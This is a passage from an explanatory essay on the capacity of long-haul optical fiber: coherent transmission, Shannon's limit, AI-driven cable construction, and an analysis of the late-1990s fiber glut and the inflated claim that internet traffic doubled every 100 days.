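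*Capacity Trends and Limits of Optical Communication Networks* (2012), also from Bell Labs, puts the growth in capacity per fiber at 10,000-fold over three decades, but only tenfold in the last. This implies 1,000-fold growth over the first two decades. On average, capacity doubled every two years in that period and every three years in the last decade. Traffic grew only a hundredfold over the same 30 years.

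### More bits in the same slot

The next large gain came from coherent transmission, which puts more bits into each slot. The receivers of the 1990s measured only the light's brightness. A coherent receiver mixes the incoming signal with light from its own laser, so it can measure both the signal's brightness and its phase, which is how far the light wave has moved through its cycle. It does this separately for two polarizations, the perpendicular directions in which the wave can vibrate, and each can carry different data.

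In a common format, the transmitter gives each pulse one of four phases, which encodes two bits. Using two polarizations doubles that to four bits, compared with one for a laser that is simply on or off. At 28 billion pulses per second, this gives 112 gigabits per second, enough for 100 gigabits of data plus the extra bits that let the receiver correct errors. Gazettabyte's *Optical transmission's era of rapid capacity growth* (2012) reports that the equipment maker Nortel fitted this much into one 50-gigahertz slot in 2009, although it split the signal between two carriers of 56 gigabits per second each.

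Winzer recalls that engineers almost brought coherent receivers to market in the 1980s, because their sensitivity would have allowed more distance between regenerators. But locking the receiver's laser to the signal with analog electronics proved very difficult, and then the optical amplifier solved the distance problem another way. By the late 2000s, the digital processors that corrected dispersion could also do the locking. Ciena's *What is coherent optics?* dates the first commercial systems to 2008. It reports that capacity per channel has since risen 40-fold, while energy per bit has fallen by more than 95 percent.

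A 40-fold gain per channel is not a 40-fold gain per fiber, because the newer channels are wider. Dividing the line rate by the width of the slot shows how well a system uses the band:

| Equipment | Line rate (Gb/s) | Slot (GHz) | Bits per second per hertz | Total in a 4.4-terahertz band (Tb/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 2.5 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| About 2000 | 10 | 50 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 2009 | 100 | 50 | 2 | 9 |
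| 2015 | 200 | 50 | 4 | 18 |
| Mid-2020s | 400 | 75 | 5.3 | 23 |
| Mid-2020s | 800 | 150 | 5.3 | 23 |

Published totals are a little higher because some systems use a slightly wider band. *Research on Survivability Strategies of Virtual Network* (2020), for instance, gives 0.24 terabits per second at the 2.5-gigabit line rate and 9.6 at 100 gigabits, both of which work out to 96 channels. Optics & Photonics News' *Scaling optical fiber networks* gives about 100 channels and 20 terabits per second for systems with line rates of up to 200 gigabits.

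Total capacity per fiber rose about 40-fold between 1998 and 2009 and less than threefold in the 15 years or so after that. Even the smaller figure may overstate the recent gain, because the highest rates don't work on every route. Packing more bits into a pulse means distinguishing more signal levels, and Winzer explains that each increase in levels shortens the distance the signal can travel.

An 800-gigabit channel carries twice as much data as a 400-gigabit one but takes up twice the spectrum, so the fiber's total capacity stays the same. Gazettabyte's *How scaling optical networks is soon to change* describes this as the new pattern. Manufacturers are moving from 130–150 billion pulses per second to 200 billion, and have begun work on 240–280 billion. Each modem will carry more, so a carrier will need fewer of them, but the band will carry hardly any more data. In the 1990s, a faster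 channel usually fitted into the same slot.

Carriers have largely adopted this equipment. Converge Digest's *Zayo adds long haul fiber routes and full 400G enablement* reports that Zayo, a large American fiber company, finished preparing its whole North American core network for 400-gigabit channels in the second quarter of 2025.

### Shannon's limit

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in 1948 that a noisy channel has a maximum rate at which it can carry data almost without error. For a fiber that uses both polarizations, the formula is:

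**capacity = 2 × bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal-to-noise ratio)**

If the band is 4.4 terahertz wide and the signal arrives with 100 times the power of the noise, the capacity is 2 × 4.4 × log₂(101), or about 59 terabits per second. Starting from Ciena's 16-channel system of 1996, engineers could have raised the capacity of Sprint's fiber almost 1,500-fold before reaching that limit, without replacing the cable. A fiber already carrying 23 terabits per second has room for a further increase of about 2.5 times.

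That last stretch is hard because capacity grows with the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. Doubling the ratio from 100 to 200 raises the capacity only from 59 to 67 terabits per second. Doubling the capacity requires squaring the ratio, to about 10,000. Winzer calculates that a system starting from a ratio of 25 decibels, or about 316, would need fiber that loses 0.0005 decibels per kilometer to double its capacity. The best fiber loses just under 0.15, about 300 times as much.

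Turning up the lasers doesn't solve the problem either, because beyond a certain power the distortion grows faster than the signal.

The limit also depends on distance, because each amplifier adds noise. On a route with ten times as many amplifiers, the ratio of 100 falls to roughly 10, and the limit for the same band falls to about 30 terabits per second. A 23-terabit system reaches three-quarters of that, which is why manufacturers can describe their equipment as close to the limit even though it carries far less than 59 terabits per second.

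Using more of the spectrum is a better way to add capacity, since capacity grows in proportion to bandwidth. A second set of amplifiers makes it possible to use the L-band, at wavelengths just longer than the standard band. Richardson and colleagues estimate that standard fiber with both bands full can carry no more than about 100 terabits per second. Winzer reports that a commercial system using both bands could already carry up to about 70 terabits per second in 2016.

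Lavery and colleagues arrive at a much higher limit, about 1,000 terabits (1 petabit) per second. They assume that receivers can undo all the distortion and that the only remaining noise comes from light arriving in separate photons. They calculate a maximum of 393 terabits per second for the two bands together at the power used in the 102-terabit experiment. Reaching 1 petabit per second in those bands would take about 100 kilowatts of light, which would destroy the fiber. Reaching it across the fiber's entire usable spectrum of 50 terahertz would take only about 10 milliwatts. Ten petabits per second would take power approaching the sun's.

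The two estimates differ tenfold because Lavery and colleagues consider an extremely short piece of fiber with an ideal receiver. Their figure is a bound that no route between cities will reach. The estimate of 100 terabits is more useful to a carrier, though it would rise if more bands became practical. Winzer doubts that they will offer much beyond the reuse of old cable, because fiber loses more light outside the standard band, amplifiers there are noisier, and the components cost more per bit.

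Either way, growth at anything like the old pace has to end. According to Nokia's *Meeting the demand for optical bandwidth over the next decade*, another 25 years of growth at 40 percent a year would require more than 40 petabits per second on one fiber. That is 40 times the more generous limit.

Researchers have passed 1 petabit per second by making fiber with several cores, each of which carries its own light. One experiment that 정 cites reached 2.15 petabits per second in 2015 with 22 cores. That is 98 terabits per second per core, almost exactly the limit that Richardson and colleagues give for a standard fiber. Extra cores in effect put several fibers into one strand, and a carrier can't add them to fiber already in the ground.

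### Why AI data centers need new cable

With the band nearly full, a carrier that needs much more capacity has to light more fibers, and once it runs out of dark ones it has to lay cable. TeleGeography's *Connecting the AI Revolution* forecasts that large content and cloud companies will use nine times as much international bandwidth in 2035 as in 2025, counting all their traffic and not just AI. Better use of the standard band might supply a factor of two or three, and more bands and more fibers would have to supply the rest.

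Location is the other reason, and it would apply even if optics were still improving as fast as in 1998, because a better laser can't help a site that has no cable. AI data centers need so much electricity that their owners build them where power is available. Fierce Network's *Zayo’s long-haul business is going gangbusters because of AI* describes demand concentrating along a limited number of corridors with available power, where new data centers need connections to nearby cities. *Nokia says AI pushes optical networks into the scale-across era* (Tomás, 2026) reports the same explanation from a Nokia executive.

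In January 2025, Zayo announced more than 5,000 miles of long-haul routes. In April 2026, with a large AI infrastructure company as its first customer, it was building 8,000 route miles, of which about 3,000 were new and the rest added cable along existing corridors. The 8,000 miles would contain more than 15 million fiber miles, an average of nearly 1,900 fibers per route, compared with about 26 on a long-distance route in 1995.

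If Zayo lit every fiber on an average route at 23 terabits per second, the route would carry about 43 petabits per second. The average route in 1995 could carry 65 gigabits per second, with one 2.5-gigabit channel on each fiber. The larger number of fibers accounts for a factor of about 70 in that difference, and the equipment at the ends accounts for a factor of more than 9,000.

Carriers are also signing long contracts to secure fiber. Verizon agreed to buy more than 80 million miles of it from Corning between 2027 and 2032, and *AT&T shores up $3bn fiber supplies with Corning* (Blackman, 2026) reports a similar deal worth more than $3 billion. Meta had already agreed to buy up to $6 billion worth, according to 李's *康宁签下Verizon数十亿美元光纤长单，AI需求从芯片层外溢至电信运营商*. DIGITIMES's *AI computing demand lifts fiber prices and volume* (2026) reports that prices had been rising since the last quarter of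 2025 and that Chinese manufacturers were expanding their factories.

These contracts don't show that long-haul cables are full. Much of Verizon's order will connect homes, and a great deal of fiber is used inside data centers. 李 cites a Corning estimate that each node in an AI data center needs about 16 times as much fiber as a traditional switch. Rising prices are good evidence that factories can't make glass fast enough, but weak evidence of how many strands between cities are still dark.

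Spending on optics is rising along with spending on fiber. In *Optical Transport Equipment Market Forecast to Grow 16 Percent in 2026* (2026), the market research firm Dell'Oro Group expected sales of optical transport equipment to pass $18 billion in 2026 for the first time since 2000, with demand exceeding supply. Sales of the equipment that links data centers grew by 40 percent in 2025, and in *AI boom reshapes optical networking as hyperscaler spending accelerates*, Tomás (2026) reports a forecast of another 40 percent for 2026. Dell'Oro holds that better optics reduce the need for new fiber without eliminating it, as Tomás (2026) reported in July in *Optical advances won't eliminate need for new fiber, says Dell'Oro*.

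That seems right for the long-haul network too, where some dark fiber remains. ISE Magazine's *AI Infrastructure Expansion Drives Record Demand for Fiber Networks and Bandwidth Capacity* reports that demand for dark fiber among Zayo's largest customers doubled between 2024 and 2025. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Verizon’s $1 Billion Google Dark Fiber Deal Highlights Importance of Optical Networks* describes a $1 billion agreement with Google under which Verizon will use existing fiber where possible and build new routes only where necessary.

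## Why did carriers lay new fiber while each fiber's capacity was multiplying?

By early 1998, a carrier could buy equipment that put 100 gigabits per second on one fiber, more than the average long-distance cable of 1995 could carry with every fiber lit. Yet new companies were burying cables with nearly four times as many fibers as that average cable. A common explanation is that DWDM took their planners by surprise. By this account, they ordered fiber assuming each one would carry a single channel, and DWDM then made most of it unnecessary.

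In the *Prospectus* (1997) for its first public sale of shares, Qwest warned investors that the prices it charged other carriers would probably keep falling. One reason was that Qwest and its competitors were installing fiber with "substantially more transmission capacity than will be needed over the short or medium term." Another was that recent advances had greatly raised the capacity of new and old fiber alike. Such warnings are usually weak evidence of what managers expect, because companies list all sorts of risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves against lawsuits. This one is more convincing than most because Qwest also explained the excess capacity, saying that fiber is a small part of the cost of construction.

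### Companies with cable and companies without

DWDM was most valuable to companies that already owned cable. AT&T, MCI, Sprint and WorldCom had national networks and could increase their capacity by changing the equipment. WorldCom bought fibers from Qwest where it still wanted more, 24 on some segments of Qwest's route and 36 on others.

Qwest had little fiber to upgrade. In March 1997 it had 900 route miles of lit fiber, in California and Texas, and it wanted about 13,000 route miles linking 92 metropolitan areas that accounted for roughly 65 percent of the country's long-distance traffic. DWDM could reduce the number of fibers needed on each path, but Qwest still needed a path to every city, however little traffic that path carried at first.

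A newcomer could also lease capacity while it prepared to build. Level 3, which had grown out of a construction and coal-mining group, did this. According to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-4 Registration Statement* (1998), the company leased about 8,300 miles of capacity from Frontier, a competing carrier, so that it could open for business late that year. It expected to replace the leased lines with its own North American intercity network of about 15,000 miles over the next four to six years. Frontier's network was 13,000 miles long and still under construction, so it was almost certainly the fibers that Frontier had bought in a cable laid by Qwest, another competitor. Continuing to lease from a competitor would have made it hard for Level 3 to become the low-cost provider, which was its stated strategy in a 2000 filing.

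Qwest also argued that a new network would be cheaper to run because its equipment sites could be up to 60 miles apart, against 20 to 45 miles on older systems. The comparison was fair for old cables that still used regenerators, but less fair for old cables with optical amplifiers, since those amplifiers could be spaced about as widely as Qwest's sites.

### Why the new cables were so large

Once a company has decided to dig, the number of fibers hardly affects the cost. Newman wrote in *Fiber bandwidth glut* (March 2001) that a cable with 144 fibers cost about as much to lay as one with 16. Level 3's O'Hara made a similar point in *Level 3 Building a Business Power at Broadband Speed* (Site Selection, 1999), saying that laying cable accounted for 70 percent of the cost of installing a network.

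Fiber made up less than a fifth of the expected cost of Qwest's network. The company expected to spend about $1.4 billion, or $108,000 per route mile, to build and activate the network, and it had committed to buying about $257 million worth of fiber. If that paid for 96 fibers along the whole route, the price was roughly $200 per fiber mile.

At that price, a 96-fiber cable costs about $10,000 more per mile than a 48-fiber one. Digging again later would cost about $70,000 per mile, by Ciena's average. Ignoring interest, the extra fibers are worth buying if the chance that the company would otherwise have to dig again is more than one in seven, or about 14 percent. Interest raises that threshold to about 22 percent if the fibers stay dark for five years and the company borrows at 9⅛ percent, the rate on the $2 billion of notes that Level 3 sold in April 1998.

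DWDM lowers that chance, since a company can add channels before it lights more fibers. But spare fibers can also be sold, and Qwest had found buyers before it finished building. Frontier and GTE each bought 24 fibers along the entire route. Together with WorldCom's purchase and some smaller contracts, these sales were to bring in about $1.0 billion. That left Qwest with at least 48 fibers across the country for a net cost of around $400 million. If Qwest had laid only those 48, it would have saved about $130 million on fiber but lost the $1 billion in sales.

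The sales also created competitors. Qwest told investors that Frontier and GTE would each have a network similar to its own in reach and potential capability. Lightwave's *Qwest Communications of Denver, CO, has activated its broadband network* (1997) reported that by the end of the year Qwest had expanded its planned network to 16,000 miles and signed five more dark-fiber deals worth about $90 million.

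Both companies also buried empty conduits. Qwest planned one spare along most of its route. Level 3 estimated eight conduits in its *Cost Sharing and IRU Agreement* (1998), a contract with a company that would share the route. The estimate had risen to 10 to 12 in Fiber Optics Online's *Level 3 Ups Conduit Installation through Inter-city Network* (1999). Level 3's finished U.S. network had 12 conduits along all 16,000 miles, according to eWEEK's *Level 3 Communications* (2001).

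An empty conduit lets a company pull through a cable of better glass later without digging, whereas a spare fiber only provides more of the same glass. Level 3 gave investors this reason for installing empty conduits in 1998. A company that buries a dozen conduits and fills one or two clearly expects the technology to change.

### How much new fiber did growth require?

Cheap glass explains why each new cable was large, but it doesn't show that the country needed more fiber. For that, the industry had a simple planning rule. Hardy (2002), in *Is too much fiber not enough?*, reports it from OFS Fitel, a fiber manufacturer that had belonged to Lucent:

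**growth in fiber needed = growth in peak demand ÷ growth in bits per fiber**

The rule uses peak demand because a network must have enough capacity for its busiest moments. It expresses growth as a multiple, so 80 percent growth is 1.8. OFS Fitel expected demand to grow by 80 percent a year and the need for fiber by 25 percent, which implies that it expected bits per fiber to grow by 44 percent (1.8 ÷ 1.44 = 1.25).

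During the boom, bits per fiber could grow much faster, by a multiple of about 2.1 a year in the largest systems. With that figure, everything depends on the forecast for traffic:

| Traffic doubles every | Traffic after one year | Fiber needed after one year | Fiber needed after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2 times | 0.95 times | 0.8 times |
| 100 days | 12.6 times | 5.9 times | About 1,240 times |

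If each fiber's capacity doubles every year, a carrier that has just filled one pair of fibers in a 96-fiber cable can keep up with traffic that also doubles every year by replacing the equipment at the ends, without ever lighting a second pair. If traffic doubles every 100 days, the carrier fills all 48 pairs in a little over two years, even with the same upgrades. Twelve conduits with 96 fibers each would last about three and a half years.

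The top row is too favorable to the old cables, because few carriers owned the best equipment on sale. If the average installed fiber gained only 50 percent a year, traffic that doubled yearly would require a third more fiber each year. On the other hand, both rows assume that all traffic grows like the Internet. *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet*, by the AT&T researchers Coffman and Odlyzko, put Internet traffic at the end of 1997 at only about a tenth of the volume of long-distance calls, which were growing by about 8 percent a year. With that mixture, even if Internet traffic had doubled every 100 days, total traffic would only have about doubled in the first year, and better equipment could have absorbed the increase. The total would then have grown sevenfold in the second year.

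The rule also depends on carriers using up the fiber they have, and they often don't. The carrier Broadwing had room for 80 channels on each fiber, but Ed DeLong, who ran its network planning, told Hardy that some new technology would probably move the company to fresh fibers before it had lit all 80. Richard Mack of the research firm KMI pointed out that companies lay cable to last 10 or 15 years, so a new one is bound to look empty at first. OFS Fitel, which sold fiber and so stood to gain, made both kinds of argument too. These are sound reasons for a carrier to light new fiber while old fiber still has room, but they don't make it necessary for several companies to dig along similar routes.

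### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

The lower row of the table was roughly accurate for about two years. Coffman and Odlyzko estimated in October 1998 that traffic on the public Internet grew about a hundredfold during 1995 and 1996, then roughly doubled each year. The claim became famous after growth had slowed.

Laser Focus World cites a telecommunications industry report that traces the claim about Internet traffic growth to a February 1997 press release from WorldCom. WorldCom owned UUNet, one of the largest companies carrying Internet traffic between cities. Later that year, a white paper from the software company Inktomi quoted UUNet's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell, as estimating that traffic doubled every 100 days.

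In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce repeated the figure in *The Emerging Digital Economy*. Margherio, Henry and colleagues attribute it to UUNet in their chapter on the Internet's infrastructure, but they state it as fact in the introduction, where more people would see it. The Associated Press then reported that traffic was doubling every 100 days, "the government said," although the figure was a network company's estimate of its own market. In a 2002 Wall Street Journal article, *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, Dreazen found that WorldCom was the only source behind both the Commerce report and similar ones from the Federal Communications Commission.

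The claim that Internet traffic was doubling about every three months persisted for years. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote in a 2000 book that data traffic had been doubling every 90 days in 1999. UUNet's chief operating officer told the Washington Post in September 2000 that Internet usage had doubled every three months for five years.

People familiar with UUNet told Dreazen that the company routinely counted capacity as traffic. WorldCom officials conceded that the number referred to the total capacity of UUNet's backbone, but denied any intention to mislead. In *off-topic*, a message to a network operators' mailing list, Odlyzko (2010) collected records that support this account. In May 2000 O'Dell spoke of UUNet's capacity doubling every four months, and at the end of that year he wrote that traffic was doubling each year while capacity grew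 eightfold.

Confusing capacity with traffic was especially harmful because the carriers were building the capacity themselves. If a carrier treats another carrier's orders for new lines as a measure of how much traffic customers are sending, every expansion seems to justify the next one.

Even the claim about capacity was implausible. In a 2001 talk, Odlyzko, in *Internet growth myths*, took UUNet's boast that its 622-megabit lines could circle the earth ten times, or about 250,000 miles, and worked backward. If capacity had grown eightfold every year since the end of 1994, the network would then have amounted to about one mile of such line. (The slide says an eighth of a mile, which counts one year too many. Either figure is absurd for a national network.)

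Anyone could also have seen from public data that traffic could not have kept doubling every three months. At the end of 1994, the main American backbone carried about 15 terabytes a month. Six years of doubling every three months would have raised that to 250 million terabytes a month, or about 5 megabits per second, day and night, for each of 150 million American users. In 2001 CAIDA, a research group that measures the Internet, made a similar calculation and noted that most people still used slow modems for about an hour a day.

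As early as 1998, Coffman and Odlyzko called the Commerce report's growth rate inaccurate. They also found an inconsistency in an interview with John Sidgmore, who ran WorldCom's Internet business. If revenue was doubling each year while the bandwidth of UUNet's links grew tenfold, as the interview claimed, prices should have fallen by a factor of five, but UUNet had not cut them by nearly that much. Doubts reached a wider public only around the end of 2000, when the Wall Street Journal ran two stories on a fiber glut. Brown's trade column, *WSJ fiber stories off the mark*, promptly dismissed them. A few weeks later, HispanicAd's *Bandwidth Glut Looming For Telecom Industry* (2001) announced a cover story in the magazine America's Network, whose editor had concluded that demand was doubling every year, not every 90 days.

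It is harder to say how much building the claim caused. It can't explain the start of Qwest's network, because Qwest had sold fiber to Frontier and WorldCom in 1996, before the February 1997 press release. It probably mattered more for the companies that raised money later. In the month of the Commerce report, Level 3 sold its $2 billion of notes, and the Wall Street analyst Jack Grubman recommended the company with the assurance that "no matter how much bandwidth is available, it will get used." Kevin Werbach, a former official at the communications regulator, told Dreazen that blaming WorldCom was like blaming the man with the starting pistol for the deaths of the sprinters. That seems too kind to WorldCom, which kept repeating the claim until 2000, though nobody had forced the other companies to build.

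### Would cheaper bandwidth bring in more money?

Grubman gave his assurance without mentioning price. Customers might well use any amount of bandwidth if it is cheap enough, but a network builder needs enough revenue to repay its debts. Many in the industry believed this would not be a problem because lower prices would raise revenue.

Revenue grows when prices fall only if the price elasticity of demand is greater than one. This elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Newman, an executive at an optical switch maker, thought that bandwidth met this condition and gave the example that if the price falls by 50 percent, traffic rises by more than 50 percent, so revenue goes up.

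The example is wrong. If a carrier halves its price and sells 50 percent more, its revenue falls by a quarter. Traffic has to more than double for revenue to rise. The mistake may have been only a slip, but it makes the condition look much easier to meet than it is.

Actual bandwidth prices fell faster, by an average of 65 percent in each of the two years before the article, according to Dreazen. To keep revenue level, carriers would have had to sell 2.9 times as much capacity each year as the year before. If sales had doubled each year, as traffic did, revenue would have fallen by 30 percent a year. Even if the lower prices had caused all of that growth, the elasticity of demand would have been only about 0.66.

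There was also direct evidence that traffic didn't jump whenever capacity increased. Odlyzko's talk covered traffic on the transatlantic link of SWITCH, the Swiss university network, from 1996 to the beginning of 2001. Its operators greatly increased capacity several times, but traffic kept growing by no more than about 100 percent a year. University users don't pay by the bit, so this doesn't measure elasticity, but it does count against Grubman's version, in which bandwidth fills up simply because it is there.

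Qwest was more cautious. It hoped cheaper long-distance service would encourage demand, but it also listed falling prices as a threat. Its plan relied on having lower costs than its competitors, so it could take their customers even in a market with too much capacity.

### What did the planners fail to foresee?

The technology to carry more data on each fiber already existed, but forecast demand was large enough to exhaust even the added capacity. *The Fiber-Optic Challenge of Information Infrastructures*, a mid-1990s paper, estimated that fiber's bandwidth could grow by a factor of 10,000 or more, and named dense wavelength division as the way to achieve this. Commercial receivers could already distinguish about 80 channels. But the paper also projected that demand from the Web would grow eightfold a year, or a billionfold in the decade to 2005. At that rate, demand would use up a ten-thousandfold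 reserve in less than four and a half years, so an investor who read the paper would still have worried about a shortage.

The speed of the change was probably more surprising. Qwest planned to use DWDM from the start, yet it put the capacity of the most advanced fiber pair on the market at about 129,000 calls, the equivalent of a single channel of 10 gigabits per second. Three years later, equipment makers were selling systems with 80 such channels. Qwest also told investors that it could not predict how technological change would affect its business.

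Even a perfect forecast of fiber capacity would have changed little. If Qwest had known in 1997 how much a fiber would carry in 2000, and had kept eight fibers for itself instead of 48, it would have saved about $107 million on fiber, less than 8 percent of the project's cost. It would still have needed the rights of way, the trench and the conduit to reach its 92 metropolitan areas. Carriers' failure to foresee how quickly DWDM would improve can explain some of the extra fibers in each cable, but it does little to explain why so many companies laid cables.

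The most revealing case is Global Crossing, which built the first transatlantic cable that didn't belong to a consortium of established telephone companies. Odlyzko learned about the company's plans as a consultant in lawsuits after the crash, and described them in a 2023 reply to Täht, in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*. Global Crossing assumed that demand would double about once a year, which was roughly correct. It planned to sell capacity to newcomers whom the established companies would otherwise overcharge. It also expected rivals to have trouble getting the special undersea fiber, the cable-laying ships and the permits.

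The last assumption was wrong, because competitors obtained all three, many of them inspired by a belief in much faster growth. Level 3 alone was planning a transatlantic system with a capacity of 1.28 terabits per second in 2000. According to the HispanicAd notice, 7 terabits per second of new undersea capacity was due worldwide in 2001, when existing cables were carrying about 0.1 terabits per second. One planned cable between India and Singapore would have had four times the undersea capacity then in use worldwide.

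The contradiction between the carriers' forecasts was visible at the time. Global Crossing was assuming twofold annual growth while WorldCom talked of tenfold. *Technology manias* (Odlyzko, 2008), a lecture on investment bubbles, describes this contradiction as one of the warning signs that investors ignored. Odlyzko found only one person who had pointed it out in print, the technology writer George Gilder, who drew the wrong conclusion from it.

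Access to land routes was no harder to get. Philip Anschutz, Qwest's chairman and main owner, held about 5 percent of the Union Pacific railroad, and Qwest was building much of its network along the railroad's tracks. In April 1998 Union Pacific also let Level 3 use 7,800 miles of its land. Lucent and Nortel would sell the same fiber and electronics to anyone who could pay, and investors were providing the funds. Established carriers could also buy the electronics and put them on cables they had already paid for.

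The expensive mistake was to assume that most rivals would not have the same technology. A company with a new cable could reasonably expect to carry each bit for less than AT&T had in 1995, but it would earn a return on the cable only if most other companies couldn't do the same. Global Crossing assumed that they couldn't, though it had the growth of traffic about right. Qwest, which didn't make that assumption, named its future competitors in its prospectus, warned that they would all push prices down together, and had already sold two of them a place in its trench.

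## How much capacity was created, and how much was used?

The potential capacity of long-distance fiber in the United States grew about 500-fold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, while demand grew only about fourfold. These estimates come from Odlyzko's talk *What caused the telecom crash*. Fiber miles increased fivefold, and the amount DWDM could send through each fiber increased a hundredfold. Even if customers had used all the capacity in 1997, they would have used only 0.8 percent of the potential capacity four years later.

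Other counts support the fivefold increase in fiber. Lightwave's *TIA calls for more U.S. optical capacity* (2002) reports that the Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), a manufacturers' trade body, found the same increase in backbone fiber between 1997 and 2000. Hecht's survey of the surplus for Laser Focus World cites an estimate by the research firm KMI that the country had 170 million kilometers of fiber at the end of 2001, 23 percent of it in long-haul systems. The long-haul share is about 24 million miles, eight times the roughly 3 million that Kraushaar's figures imply for the end of 1995.

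### How demand grew fourfold

Odlyzko divided the bandwidth that long-distance networks had at the end of 1997 among three kinds of service and applied a growth rate to each. The middle category, private lines, includes circuits that companies lease for their own use and similar business data networks.

| Service | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Growth per year | Size after four years (1997 total = 1) |
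|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 0.10 × 2⁴ = 1.60 |
| Private lines and similar networks | 45% | 40% | 0.45 × 1.4⁴ = 1.73 |
| Voice | 45% | 10% | 0.45 × 1.1⁴ = 0.66 |
| Total | 100% | | 3.99 |

The Internet grew 16-fold in this calculation, but it started as a tenth of the total. Voice started at nearly half and grew by less than 50 percent in four years.

The shares come from the 1998 study by Coffman and Odlyzko, who put the growth of private lines at only 15 to 20 percent a year. The talk's rate is probably higher because the same category includes other business networks, which were doubling every year. With the study's figures for each network, the total grows 3.6 to 3.8 times.

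The result is more sensitive to the Internet's growth rate. Carriers didn't publish their traffic, so Coffman and Odlyzko had to estimate it. The five largest public exchange points, where Internet companies hand traffic to one another, carried about 1,200 terabytes a month at the end of 1997. Assuming that 30 percent of backbone traffic passed through such points, the total was about 4,000 terabytes a month. They checked this against an estimate based on MCI, which reported 170 terabytes a week and carried perhaps 20 to 30 percent of the traffic. That implied a total of 2,500 to 3,700 terabytes a month.

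Odlyzko's December 2002 talk, *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, gives an estimate of 40,000 to 70,000 terabytes a month for December 2001, about 16 times the 1997 level, or one doubling a year. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) uses "doubling" loosely, for anything from 70 to 150 percent growth a year. At those extremes, total demand would have grown by a factor of between 3.2 and 6.3. The research firm RHK also found that American Internet traffic doubled in 2001 and put growth in 2002 at 85 percent.

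Demand in this account means the bandwidth of the lines customers used, not the number of bits they sent. Companies used only 3 to 5 percent of their private lines' capacity, averaged over a week, so these lines carried roughly a tenth as much traffic as the telephone network despite having almost as much bandwidth. Traffic measured in bits grew even more slowly than bandwidth, because telephone calls made up more than 80 percent of traffic in 1997. Coffman and Odlyzko estimate that total long-distance traffic only about doubled in the three years to the end of 2000.

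The fourfold figure would understate what customers wanted if scarce capacity had been holding traffic back. When JANET, the British academic network, doubled its link to the United States in May 1998, its daily records show that traffic rose by less than a third and average weekday utilization fell from nearly 60 percent to about 35 percent. The old link had therefore held back some traffic, but much less than a press release implied when it described brisk use of the new capacity, with afternoon levels above 80 of the available 90 megabits per second.

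Data from local telephone companies show no surge either. Galbi's *Growth in the “New Economy”* finds that the bandwidth they sold on dedicated lines between their exchanges grew by about 33 percent a year from 1995 to 1999, the same rate as from 1989 to 1994.

### What does the factor of 100 compare?

The hundredfold increase per fiber is much less certain than the other two numbers. The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond's figures imply only a 40-fold increase between 1996 and 2000. Odlyzko's talk gives no starting or finishing capacity for the hundredfold increase. The December 2002 talk gives the capacity of a full fiber as 800 gigabits per second. A hundredfold increase to that capacity would have started from 8 gigabits per second, or about three of the older 2.5-gigabit channels.

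That is a reasonable guess at what a typical long-distance fiber carried in 1997, when many still had one channel and some had four or eight. But it is well below the 40 gigabits per second of the system Sprint installed in 1996. The factor of 100 therefore seems to come from comparing a typical fiber at the start with the best equipment at the end.

| Comparison | Start (Gb/s) | End (Gb/s) | Growth per fiber | Growth with 5 times the fiber | Growth relative to demand |
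|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best equipment at both dates | 40 | 800 | 20 | 100 | 25 |
| Richmond Fed | 2.5 | 100 | 40 | 200 | 50 |
| Odlyzko | 8 (implied) | 800 | 100 | 500 | 125 |
| One channel to best equipment | 2.5 | 800 | 320 | 1,600 | 400 |

Potential capacity depends on the equipment on sale at each date, so the top row is the most consistent comparison. It also agrees with Coffman and Odlyzko's 2001 paper, which describes the capacity of each fiber as roughly doubling every year. Four doublings give a 16-fold increase per fiber, not a 100-fold one, so a hundredfold increase in potential capacity is easier to defend than a 500-fold one.

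Even this estimate may be too high, because not every fiber was suited to 80 channels. Odlyzko, in *Implications for the Long Distance Network*, describes systems of about 800 gigabits per second as widely deployed, but Hecht gives 8 to 40 channels as the typical range. The choice of baseline greatly changes the size of the surplus but hardly affects the main conclusion, because potential capacity grew 25 times as much as demand even under the most cautious assumptions in the table.

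### How much had carriers lit by 2002?

Hecht's survey cites measurements from around the end of 2002. TeleGeography, a research firm that tracks telecommunications capacity, estimated that only 10 percent of fibers carried traffic and that only 10 percent of the channels on those fibers were lit, which means that 1 percent of potential capacity was lit. The firm estimated that the routes into Chicago had a potential capacity of 1,800 terabits per second, of which 1.3 percent was lit. In Europe, 1.8 percent was lit.

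Undersea cables had less spare capacity, because they can power only a limited number of amplifiers and carry fewer channels per fiber. Carriers had lit 2.7 of a potential 12.3 terabits per second across the Atlantic, or 22 percent, and 1.3 of 7.0 across the Pacific, or 19 percent. They had lit a much smaller share within Asia, at 1.1 of 30.6 terabits per second, and between North and South America, at less than 0.3 of 4.9.

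Traffic was lower still. Odlyzko put average American Internet backbone traffic in late 2002 at about 300 gigabits per second, less than half of what one full fiber could carry. RHK estimated 500 for North America. The comparison with a single fiber is a little unfair, because the traffic ran between many cities and peaked at three to four times the average. Still, the busiest Internet route, between New York and Washington, had only about 140 gigabits per second of Internet capacity in mid-2002. That equals 14 channels of 10 gigabits per second, while several hundred strands of fiber crossed the continent from coast to coast.

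Much of the lit capacity was idle too. RHK estimated that traffic used only 5 to 15 percent of the fully equipped Internet backbone. Some of this slack was normal, because networks need backup paths and slow down when their lines are nearly full. Each standard line rate was also four times the one below it, so a carrier that outgrew a 2.5-gigabit line had to buy a 10-gigabit one. Competition added to the slack, because about 40 companies ran Internet backbones, often side by side, and each needed its own reserve.

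These estimates are less precise than they look. TeleGeography's percentages imply that about 23 terabits per second were lit into Chicago alone. But WHTop's *TeleGeography Releases Metro Fiber Data* (2002) describes a study by the same firm that implies only about 0.18 terabits per second of long-haul bandwidth through six large metropolitan markets combined. The smaller figure probably covers only Internet links, and the larger one all working equipment.

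### Where does "2.7 percent" come from?

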